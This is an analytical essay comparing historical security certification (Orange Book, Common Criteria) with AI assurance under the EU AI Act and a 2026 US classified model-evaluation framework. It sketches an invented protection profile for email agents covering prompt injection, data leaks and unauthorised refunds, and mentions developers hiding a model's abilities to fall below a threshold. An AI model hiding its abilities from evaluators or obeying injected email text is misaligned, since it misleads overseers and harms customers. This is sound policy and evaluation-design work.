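| Most prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child abuse material | None (the Omnibus added it) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

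So in December 2026 neither imaginary vendor has to assess anything for another year. A vendor that launches before its date may be exempt for longer, because systems already on the market have to meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make its product safer.

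The designation of notified bodies is also at an early stage. The Omnibus was still setting out the codes that each body uses to specify what it is competent to assess. Three of the codes concern biometrics, one covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers.

Organisations that already assess medical devices and other Annex I products may assess the AI in those products while they wait for designation under the Act, if national authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. This does not help the biometric vendor, whose product falls under none of the Annex I laws. If both the standards and the notified bodies are late, the vendor may have no lawful way to put a new system on the market after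 December 2027.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed those demands while making mostly cosmetic changes. The delay left the list of requirements in place, but some of the changes affect how thoroughly an assessor examines a system.

### General-purpose models

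The models inside these products need no conformity assessment and carry no CE marking, because they have no single intended use to assess. The Act instead requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open models are exempt from the first two requirements. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their reach or capabilities could harm society on a large scale.

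The Act presumes systemic risk if the training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens,

*C* ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

so it is just above the threshold. With half as much data it would be below.

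The threshold has a practical advantage over the companies' capability levels, because a developer can calculate it before training begins and the result doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the model. But it measures training compute, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, and by letting a provider above it argue that its model does not. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

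A provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Most providers are expected to show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2025. Signatories write a safety framework much like the companies' own policies and send the AI Office a report on each model. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

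The Code uses "assurance" for one of four responsibilities that a company must allocate among its people, alongside risk oversight, risk ownership, and support and monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Those responsible for assurance report to the company's own board on whether its risk management works. This is useful, but the public doesn't learn from it how well anyone examined a given model.

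Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

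METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent, but a provider cannot legally refuse the AI Office. The Omnibus also gave the office strong powers over some finished systems, mainly those built on their provider's own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. These powers would support an audit well above AAL-1. However, the Act does not require the office to use them on every model, or to publish how deeply it investigated when it does use them.

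### Why the Act has no assurance levels

Like the Yellow Book, the Act starts from how people will use a system. But under the Yellow Book, a higher risk index meant a higher Orange Book class, with more features and deeper scrutiny. Under the AI Act, all high-risk systems face essentially the same requirements, and the depth of scrutiny depends on the legal category. For example, a remote face recognition system may get an outside assessor, but a CV-screening tool does not, however many people it screens.

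EU product law does vary the depth of assessment. It has eight standard procedures, called modules A to H, and lawmakers choose among them for each kind of product. In module A the manufacturer checks its own work. In module H a notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's whole quality system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VII largely mirrors a variant of module H. The module letters are not assurance levels, though, because they do not form a single scale and do not appear on the product.

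Lawmakers had practical reasons not to grade conformity. The Commission built the Act on the existing framework for product safety to avoid assessing the same product twice, once for its AI and once for everything else. That framework decides whether a product may be sold anywhere in the single market, which requires only a yes or no. If the CE marking carried a grade, a national authority or large buyer might insist on a higher one, and vendors could again face different demands in different countries.

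Cost and capacity mattered too. The Commission's guide to product rules advises lawmakers to choose the least burdensome modules that suit the product and its hazards. The preamble to the AI Act justifies limiting outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers are experienced in product safety and AI involves different kinds of risk. This seems fair, since a notified body with no expertise in hiring software would charge a fee for a certificate that added little confidence.

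Jacobs and colleagues make specific criticisms of internal control, though they might favour outside assessors because they work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets organisations that carry out assessments. They object that internal control requires only a one-time check of the provider's quality management system, and nobody later confirms that the provider still follows it. This matters for AI because a system's performance may decline in use and a single inspection of a black box establishes little.

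They also found a gap in how the Act classifies products. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from one. Custom-made diagnostic software whose mistakes could kill a patient might therefore fall outside the high-risk requirements. The exemptions in older product laws were mostly written without considering the dangers AI could add to a product.

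The final text of the Omnibus largely answers another of their criticisms. Under the original Act, some AI in Annex I products could pass without anyone assessing the provider's quality management system. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have fixed this but, as Jacobs and colleagues warned, would have let some assessors examine the organisation without examining the AI. The final text requires assessment of both the quality management system and the AI, and adds the later audits from Annex VII.

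Raposo's complaint that the Act requires too much of vendors and the complaint that it requires too little checking can both be right. The CV vendor has to produce a lot of documentation, but no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale. Suppose a competitor hires independent auditors to test its tool on thousands of real applications and repeat its bias measurements. Both tools carry the same CE marking, so an employer can't tell from it which one was independently tested.

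A separate published grade could show that difference without changing who may sell what. The EU already grades cybersecurity certificates under the Cybersecurity Act. A similar scheme for AI could stay voluntary and supplement the CE marking. It would suit high-risk systems better than general-purpose models, because a high-risk system such as a CV tool has a stated purpose and a fixed list of requirements that auditors could grade the evidence against.

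The Commission can also extend assessment by notified bodies to CV tools and the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence about internal control for some time. Providers don't have to assess these systems until December 2027, and the declarations they sign then won't show whether they tested thoroughly or only completed the paperwork.

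## Who decides what is evaluated, and against which criteria?

Under the EU AI Act, legislators choose which systems need an assessment, and private standards bodies write most of the technical detail. For the Orange Book, the US government wrote the criteria and its own evaluators interpreted them. The Common Criteria let vendors choose what to submit, but the United States now holds every product in a category to one shared list of requirements.

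### How IBM's RACF ended up in class C1

RACF is an IBM product that adds access control to MVS, an IBM mainframe operating system. The 1982 draft of the Orange Book named RACF as an example for C2, but the evaluators rated it C1 in 1984. That is the only C1 rating in Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998.

The available documents don't give a reason. Lipner recalls that people at the time attributed it to leftover data. C2 requires that a new file contain nothing from deleted files, and RACF did not ensure this. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system down too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the control and got its C2 rating at about the same time.

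IBM could have foreseen that problem, because the requirement was in the text. Other disputes concerned words that the text left open to interpretation. At C2, for example, a system must control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Two running programs can also exchange messages through a channel in memory, and the vendor has to add access control and logging to that channel only if it counts as a named object. The people who drafted the criteria had worked together for years and probably agreed on what the criteria meant. But most of the evaluators had not helped draft them, and they didn't have the draft's examples, which the Center had removed before publication.

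In 1985 the Center's evaluation staff opened an online forum where evaluators and vendors could discuss the criteria. By 2000 it held more than 2,500 entries. Most discussed technical questions, such as whether the login and logging rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up the printouts and tapes anyway. Some were adversarial in tone. An entry from March 1988 gave a definition of "security relevant" that no engineer could design a product to meet: "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

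A former employee of one vendor told Lipner about an unusual distributed system whose trusted computing base ran on its own microcomputer. The evaluators wanted the trusted computing base to be isolated even on a computer used only for administration, where no untrusted program or user could attack it. The former employee thought the evaluators made up an interpretation whenever a product didn't work the way they expected. The Center later set up a formal process for interpretations, which vendors found opaque and one-sided.

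Lipner's account may favour the vendors, since he later worked for Microsoft. The evaluators were trying to treat very different products alike, and no text from 1983 could have settled every case in advance. But vendors often learned what a requirement meant only after they had built the product, when changing it was expensive.

### When the vendor draws the boundary

The Common Criteria moved much of the power over what is evaluated to the vendor, whose security target defines what the evaluators examine. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how this works in the laboratory and sorts the ways evaluations fail into nine classes. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that organises what a field already knows.) Patel evaluated network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

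| Class | What goes wrong | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E1, scoping | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or hollow | The vendor sets it before checking what evidence it can produce |
| E2, profile conformance | The product can't do what the protection profile demands | The vendor picks a profile to enter a market, then compares it with the product |
| E3, requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target | Staff copy claims from old documents or specification sheets |
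| E4, evidence | Documents and test records don't support the verdict | People treat evidence as a by-product |
| E5, cryptography | The vendor can't document parts it got from suppliers | Nobody at the vendor built or checked those parts |
| E6, test coverage | Testing is thin where the product is hard to test | Designers never planned for testing |
| E7, vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Finding flaws is open-ended, but an evaluation has to stop |
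| E8, guidance | Customers don't reach the evaluated configuration | Nobody tried the manual on a new device |
| E9, drift | The product and its settings change after certification | The scheme certifies one version at one moment |

Patel drew on the standard, its evaluation methodology, American protection profiles, the published documents of certified products and laboratory experience. To enter the taxonomy, a failure had to recur across vendors, belong to an identifiable step of the evaluators' work and be preventable by the product team. E7 and E9 do not fit the last condition well, because Patel blames both on the evaluation model itself.

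The taxonomy describes how evaluations fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Its first-hand evidence comes from one person at one laboratory, and confidentiality rules kept clients' cases out of it. Public documents support E1 and E2 fairly directly, while E8 relies more on what Patel saw at work.

A vendor can draw the boundary of an evaluation badly in three ways. If the boundary is too wide, the vendor has to supply design evidence for components it didn't write, such as a bundled library, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out functions that customers depend on. The third way is harder to notice, because the vendor can declare that something outside the product performs a security function, and that function then becomes an assumption that nobody tests.

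A database vendor might leave login to the customer's company directory, log storage to a separate server and encryption to the operating system. Each choice is reasonable, because many customers already have these services. But the evaluators then have little to examine except the rules on who may read which table, even though the certificate still carries the database's name.

Vendors don't have complete freedom to set the boundary of what is evaluated. Patel found a security target whose revision history records that the vendor had enlarged the boundary to satisfy the certifier. In another, for Red Hat's JBoss software, the boundary both grew and shrank during the evaluation. Such changes are expensive because the test plans and documents have to change too. Patel advises vendors to name, before they sign a contract, the person who will supply evidence for each component inside the boundary.

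### One profile for every product

Exact conformance takes most of these choices away from the vendor. The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), adopted it in place of EALs after deciding that examining design documents in detail brought little benefit. A firewall's security target has to match the protection profile requirement for requirement, and the vendor can choose only among options the profile offers. The laboratory then runs tests the scheme has already published. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the standard.

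Buyers can compare products fairly, because two certified firewalls have met the same requirements. But the grades are gone, so a vendor that wants deeper scrutiny has no higher level to aim for. The people who write the profile also gain much influence, because they decide in advance what every product of that type should do.

Patel's class E2 covers products that don't fit the profile. For example, one profile required devices to store their audit records locally, but a product on sale had no local storage. Sometimes the whole design is wrong for the profile, such as when the profile describes a self-contained appliance and the product is a program that runs on somebody else's machine. The vendor then has to change the product, renegotiate what it claims or give up. Patel says the vendor could have found the mismatch beforehand with a spreadsheet and a week of one engineer's time.

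Arguments about wording continued under exact conformance, and NIAP settles them in numbered technical decisions. The ones Patel cites run from number 9 in 2015 to number 592 in 2021. Two of them concern how a vendor can prove that a device has erased an encryption key. Flash memory spreads writes over many cells to reduce wear, so a copy of the key may survive in a cell that the software can no longer reach. The Orange Book forum was full of the same kind of question, but a vendor can now look up the ruling before it designs its next product.

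### The configuration in the manual

The vendor's manual also affects what the evaluators examine, because they follow it to set up the product. According to Patel, steps can be missing or out of order, or the manual may use a menu name that changed two versions ago. Some settings disappear when the device restarts. Evaluators who make a mistake must sometimes reset the device and start again, even though they have the security target and the test plan to help them, which a customer's administrator does not.

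These are examples of class E8. Another problem is that vendors usually describe the certified settings in a separate supplement, while administrators work from the ordinary manual. Better instructions would not solve this, because an organisation can run a certified product for years without anyone learning that the supplement exists. The evaluators may therefore have examined a configuration that almost nobody uses.

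Patel's best remedy is a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. AI services need something similar even more, because a customer who uses a language model over the internet can't inspect the filters, hidden instructions or model version behind it and has to rely on the provider to report them.

### A model, a product or a company?

People disagree about what kind of thing to evaluate when the product is an AI system, which is a more basic disagreement than the one over where to draw a firewall's boundary.

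| Target | What evaluators can establish | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model | What it can do, including with its refusals switched off | How filters, tools and permissions change the risk |
| A product with its safeguards | How it behaves in a stated use | The developer's other systems, and theft of the weights |
| A company | Whether it knows about, controls and protects all its systems | Whether one product suits one customer's task |

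The EU AI Act applies its high-risk rules to products and its systemic-risk rules to models. The White House accord of September 2026 concerns companies. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued in May for choosing developers instead of individual models for review. The advocacy group reasons that a system's abilities come from the model, the computing power it uses and the scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). A model that fails to find a software flaw in one attempt might find it with better tools and a thousand attempts, so evaluators who test the model alone could underestimate its abilities.

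Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, to avoid what they call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an AI company may run a public chatbot, special versions for large customers, research models, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. Auditors could correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled but miss a poorly controlled internal tool.

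Suppose a company has 20 systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditors examine two that they pick at random. The chance that they miss the dangerous one is

18 ÷ 20 = 90%.

If the company picks the two systems, the chance could be 100%. This is the AI version of drawing a boundary too narrowly. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge, instead of only confirming results on tests the company selected.

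Auditing the company can lead to the opposite error. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes with a chatbot needs to know how often the summaries are wrong. The hospital won't learn this from a finding that the developer has sound governance and guards its weights well. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will focus on a single component, as long as the auditors explain how it relates to the rest of the company.

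What evaluators examine should depend on the claim being certified. To check claims about dangerous abilities, they need to test the model with good tools and plenty of computing power. For claims about a particular use, they need to test the finished product, and they can only check claims that no riskier system exists elsewhere at the company itself. A certificate should at least state whether the evaluators examined the model, the product or the company.

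### A protection profile for email agents

A single use is narrow enough for a protection profile. The sketch below is invented and covers AI agents that answer customers' email.

The profile would first define the boundary of the evaluation, so that vendors could not leave out inconvenient parts of the system. The target of evaluation would include the model, its instructions, its filters, the code that controls its tools, and its connection to the customer database, but not the company's mail server.

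The profile would then list the threats. A stranger might try prompt injection or pretend to be another customer. The agent might send someone another person's records or promise a refund that the company never authorised. The profile could assume that administrators are competent and honest. It would forbid vendors to assume that incoming emails are harmless, because that assumption would remove the main threat from the evaluation.

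| Requirement | How evaluators would test it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent writes only to the customer who started the conversation or to approved addresses | Send forbidden commands straight to the tool code, bypassing the model |
| It can open only the record of a customer whose identity it has checked | Ask for a second customer's record in the same conversation |
| It cannot issue a refund above a set limit without a person's approval | Try refunds just below, at and above the limit |
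| Prompt injection succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Send a large set of unpublished attacks |
| It reports its model version, filters and permissions on request | Change each one and check the report |

Most of these requirements concern permissions, as a firewall's do, but the one about prompt injection concerns how a trained model behaves. Patel points out that profiles depend on lists, such as the encryption methods a device supports, which evaluators can check item by item. A trained model's behaviour can't be listed this way, and Patel considers it unclear what a requirement for such a component should state.

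A statistical requirement is one possible answer. If the true success rate of attacks were *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, evaluators need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995.

About 3,000 attacks without a single success would be enough. If one attack succeeded, they would need about 4,700 in all.

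This result applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker keeps trying until an attack works and then reuses it, rather than drawing attacks at random. So the number is useful for comparing two agents but much less useful for predicting how long either would withstand a determined criminal.

The test also loses its value if vendors see the attacks in advance. Patel encourages vendors of ordinary products to rehearse the published tests, because a vendor that finds its firewall accepting an invalid certificate will fix the firewall. By contrast, a developer that trains a model on 3,000 known attacks may teach it to resist those and little else. Whoever writes an AI profile would have to publish the requirement, the kinds of attack and the pass mark, but keep the attacks themselves secret and replace them regularly.

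### The NSA's classified benchmark

The US government has chosen much greater secrecy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Computer Security Center, which published the Orange Book, was part of the same agency.

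The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

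Designation as a covered model, like the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, concerns what a model can do. It is therefore not a pass or a fail, and it gives buyers no assurance about the model's safeguards.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That requirement may lead developers to doubt how voluntary the scheme is.

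A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the AI model evaluation framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials went through it with several large technology companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or the trusted partners.

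According to details leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It also excludes open models, which is a strange gap in a scheme about cyberattacks, because a developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded its weights.

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

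### Should the criteria be secret?

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. There are good reasons to hide at least the test tasks. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against such gaming.

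The case for a secret threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold might get its model to score just below it by hiding the model's abilities, which would mislead the government, or by removing them, which would make the public safer. A secret threshold discourages developers from removing abilities as well as from hiding them.

These arguments hardly apply to the procedural rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and who receives early access. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House could therefore publish the framework without declassifying any tests.

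In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They support the aim of safe innovation but object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that secrecy creates a commercial problem because the large companies have seen the rules, while officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Semafor adds that companies without a briefing may stay out of the scheme because they don't know what they would be joining.

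Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more regulation than Thierer does, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the more technical objection that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, because their contracts restrict outside work. The government would still make the final decision. The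 Federation also wants the national standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners. It admits that the extra step would take time and resources.

The proposal has a precedent in the Orange Book evaluations, where staff from MITRE and similar centres worked alongside government employees. The Center also both published the criteria and judged products against them, the combination that worries the Federation. Publishing the criteria partly made up for this, because vendors could quote the text back at the evaluators, as they did for years on the forum. IBM and its competitors could look up the C2 requirement that RACF had probably failed. Under the executive order, the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

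## Can evaluation keep up with new versions?

Developers keep changing the products that evaluators assess. An Orange Book class applied to only one software release on one hardware base, so even a minor revision was unrated until someone evaluated it, as Chokhani (1992) explained. Common Criteria certificates have the same limit.

### How long evaluations took

In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), Anderson writes that Orange Book evaluations could take two or three years and blames the slow pace of government work. Anderson also writes that evaluated products were "always obsolete", though this is a critic's summary rather than a measurement.

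The evaluators started before a product was finished. According to the National Academies, they usually finished commenting on a vendor's plans six to eight months before release, and vendors typically began shipping while the evaluators were still testing the final version. Customers therefore waited less than the full two or three years for a rating.

Some products became outdated before their evaluation was finished. The Standard Mail Guard passed email between classified and less classified networks, and its developers were aiming for an A1 rating. They completed the proofs and tests and shipped it, but never finished the evaluation. Smith (2013), who worked on the project, recalls in *TCSEC* that the software was hard to move to newer hardware and that the NSA didn't want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

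Common Criteria evaluations were not much faster. Smith cites government figures from 2006 showing that an EAL4 evaluation took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. A Cisco manager quoted in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) thought six months should be the limit. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed agencies that had bought evaluated products, and 10 of 18 complained that the listed products were not the latest versions (GAO 2006).

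Meanwhile, software began to change faster. Anderson writes that phones and laptops were getting monthly security patches by about 2010, and Patel describes products with weekly or even daily releases.

### When the certificate arrives too late

Suppose evaluators start on the day a version comes out and take a time *T*, while the vendor releases a new version every *c*. Each version has a certificate only from *T* until its successor appears at *c*. The current version is therefore certified for a share of the time equal to

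(*c* − *T*) ÷ *c* if *T* < *c*, and 0 if *T* ≥ *c*.

If an evaluation takes 12 months and the vendor releases a new version every quarter, the certificate for the first version arrives as the vendor releases its fifth. If the laboratory then starts on the fifth, the newest certified version will always be between 12 and 24 months old. With more staff, the laboratory could evaluate every version in parallel, but each version would still be four releases old when its certificate arrived.

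If the evaluators check only what has changed since the last certified version, in a shorter time *d*, the share becomes

(*c* − *d*) ÷ *c*.

With quarterly releases and one month for each check, this gives (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 67%. But the vendor needs a certified version to start from. If the first evaluation takes 12 months, the evaluators then have to examine four releases' worth of changes to catch up.

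AI companies can release new models much faster than this. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, three newer models would come out during a six-week audit, which is near the short end for AAL-1.

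| Case | New version every | Time to certificate | Share of time the current version is certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full evaluation, quarterly releases | 3 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Changes only, quarterly releases | 3 months | 1 month | 67% |
| Changes only, monthly patches | 1 month | 1 month | 0 |
| Full AI audit, Google's autumn pace | 12 days | 6 weeks | 0 |
| Changes only, Google's autumn pace | 12 days | 1 week | 43% |
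| Changes only, Google's autumn pace | 12 days | 2 days | 84% |

In the last three rows, each model replaces the one before. If a company instead kept every model on sale for seven weeks, a six-week audit would cover each one for (7 − 6) ÷ 7 = 14% of that time, and auditors would be running three or four audits at once.

### Ratings maintenance under the Orange Book

The NSA introduced the Rating Maintenance Phase, or RAMP, in the late 1980s because it did not have enough evaluators to examine every release. RAMP gave most of the work to the vendor. Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues (1995), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2*, set out the procedure:

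1. During the original evaluation, the vendor writes a plan for managing changes, which the evaluators must approve. A senior executive with the power to block changes takes responsibility for it.
2. The vendor appoints security analysts, who attend an NSA course.
3. The analysts review every change and record what it was, which code and documents it affected, and what they concluded about security.
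4. They update and rerun the security tests, and audit a sample of their own records at least once before each new rating. They also send the NSA a status report every quarter.
5. When a new version is ready, the vendor reports all the changes since the last rated version, and an analyst defends the report before a board of senior evaluators.
6. NSA managers decide whether to extend the rating.

The NSA could also audit the vendor's records. It did more of the checking for systems rated B2 or higher. A board reviewed planned changes before the work began and could add NSA evaluators to the analysis, because the vendor's analysts were usually developers. Most changes also required new attempts to break into the system. Even a faster processor could weaken security by speeding up a covert channel.

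The difficult part was deciding when a product had changed too much for this procedure. Two changes that were each safe alone could conflict if one relied on a condition that the other removed. Chokhani hoped that experience would produce a threshold for requiring a full evaluation. Three years later, Bergendahl and colleagues still had no objective measure of "too much" change, and the NSA reserved the right to demand a new evaluation.

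There is little evidence of how well RAMP worked. Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations includes several versions of some products, so vendors did get newer versions rated. But the table lists only 17 evaluations for 1994, the busiest year, and doesn't show how many of those ratings came through RAMP.

### Assurance continuity under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria handles new versions through *assurance continuity*. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) explains that this term covers both maintaining existing certificates and re-evaluation. The vendor describes what has changed, works out how the change affects the evidence behind the certificate, and then submits an *impact analysis report*. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules that the participating countries share, lists what the report must contain.

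If the national scheme accepts that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version, which JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* calls a "maintained" target of evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, though the evaluators can reuse earlier results for the parts it doesn't affect.

In Japan, a change qualifies for maintenance only if the developer can verify, without a third-party evaluation, that it does not harm assurance. IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, also requires vendors who use maintenance repeatedly to compare the product with both the originally certified version and the last maintained one. This guards against small changes adding up to a large one. Maintenance does not postpone the certificate's expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

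These procedures make *d* much shorter than *T*, but they have not kept certified products current. When the 10 agencies complained about old versions in 2006, American vendors could already ask for a check of only the changes. Maintenance also gives buyers weaker evidence than the original certificate does, because it relies largely on the developer's analysis.

### The patch dilemma

Delay is most dangerous when the new version fixes a security flaw. In Patel's class E9, which covers what happens after certification, every operator of a certified product faces a choice the day the vendor issues a patch. They can install it and no longer run the certified version, or keep running certified code with a known flaw.

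Suppose the vendor issues a patch every month and the scheme takes two months to accept each one. An operator who installs only certified versions will always lack at least the two latest patches, and attackers can study each patch to learn what it fixed. Patel recommends designing products so that patches change the evaluated functions as little as possible, and stating in the manual which kinds of update preserve the evaluated configuration.

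A product can also leave its certified state without a version change. An administrator might turn on an old encryption method for one customer, or change a setting while investigating a fault and forget to change it back. The certificate doesn't show this, and Patel notes that nobody is responsible for watching for it.

Roger Schell, who helped create the Orange Book, took a more radical position at a 2013 panel, arguing that a properly evaluated system should never need security patches. He and some NSA veterans cited a Multics system that had run at the agency for 20 years without any patches. Smith, who had used Multics systems that did receive fixes, objected that nobody offered evidence that the unpatched one had stayed secure.

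The provider of a hosted AI service decides for all its customers when to update. If it changes a filter on Tuesday to block a jailbreak published on Monday, every customer gets the fix, and none can stay on the version that auditors examined. Anyone who runs a downloaded model must still choose between installing a fix and keeping the examined version.

### What counts as a material change to a model?

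Under RAMP, a change was security-relevant if it directly affected a mechanism that enforced the security policy or the data that mechanism relied on. Analysts could often tell by tracing which modules the change touched. They could not do the same for a retrained neural network, because any weight may contribute to any answer. A developer might train a model to write better poetry and find that it also refuses fewer dangerous requests.

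An auditor should therefore assume that any change to the weights could be material until tests suggest otherwise. Other changes can matter as much, such as new instructions, weaker filters, an extra tool or more computing time for each answer.

Developers have a reason to keep changes small enough to avoid a new certification, wherever the threshold is set. Boeing wanted to put larger engines on its 737 without redesigning the airframe so much that regulators would treat it as a new aircraft, which would have taken far longer to certify. The position of the engines made the plane harder to control at high speed, so Boeing added software to compensate, as Anderson recounts. A design error in that software led to two crashes that killed 346 people. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification gives AI developers a similar incentive.

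### Reviewing a model before release

If an audit takes time *T* and auditors start a time *a* before release, customers wait only *T* − *a* after release. With *a* = *T*, the model has its certificate on the first day, but the developer has to hold back a finished model for the whole audit. If a new model came out every 12 days and each review took 30 days, the maximum in the US government's voluntary framework, two or three models would be under review at any time.

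For this remedy, a material change is any difference in the weights, instructions, filters or tools between the system reviewed and the system released. Developers can show that the weights are the same by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The review doesn't cover changes the developer makes after release, including adjustments to filters to stop new attacks. It also can't show how millions of users will try to use the model.

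### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if a key assumption no longer holds. For the email agent from earlier sections, an invented certificate might include these conditions:

| Stated assumption | A material change | What auditors would check again |
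| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent uses the model that the auditors tested | The provider retrains or replaces the model | Resistance to prompt injection, and the accuracy of replies |
| The agent can only read records and send email | The company lets it issue refunds | The permission code, and attacks that aim at refunds |
| A filter checks every outgoing message | Someone turns the filter off for one customer | All messages to that customer |
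| Incoming emails contain only text | Customers can attach images | Attacks hidden in images |
| No known attack succeeds more than once in 1,000 attempts | A researcher publishes a better attack | The agent's defences, even if nobody has changed the agent |

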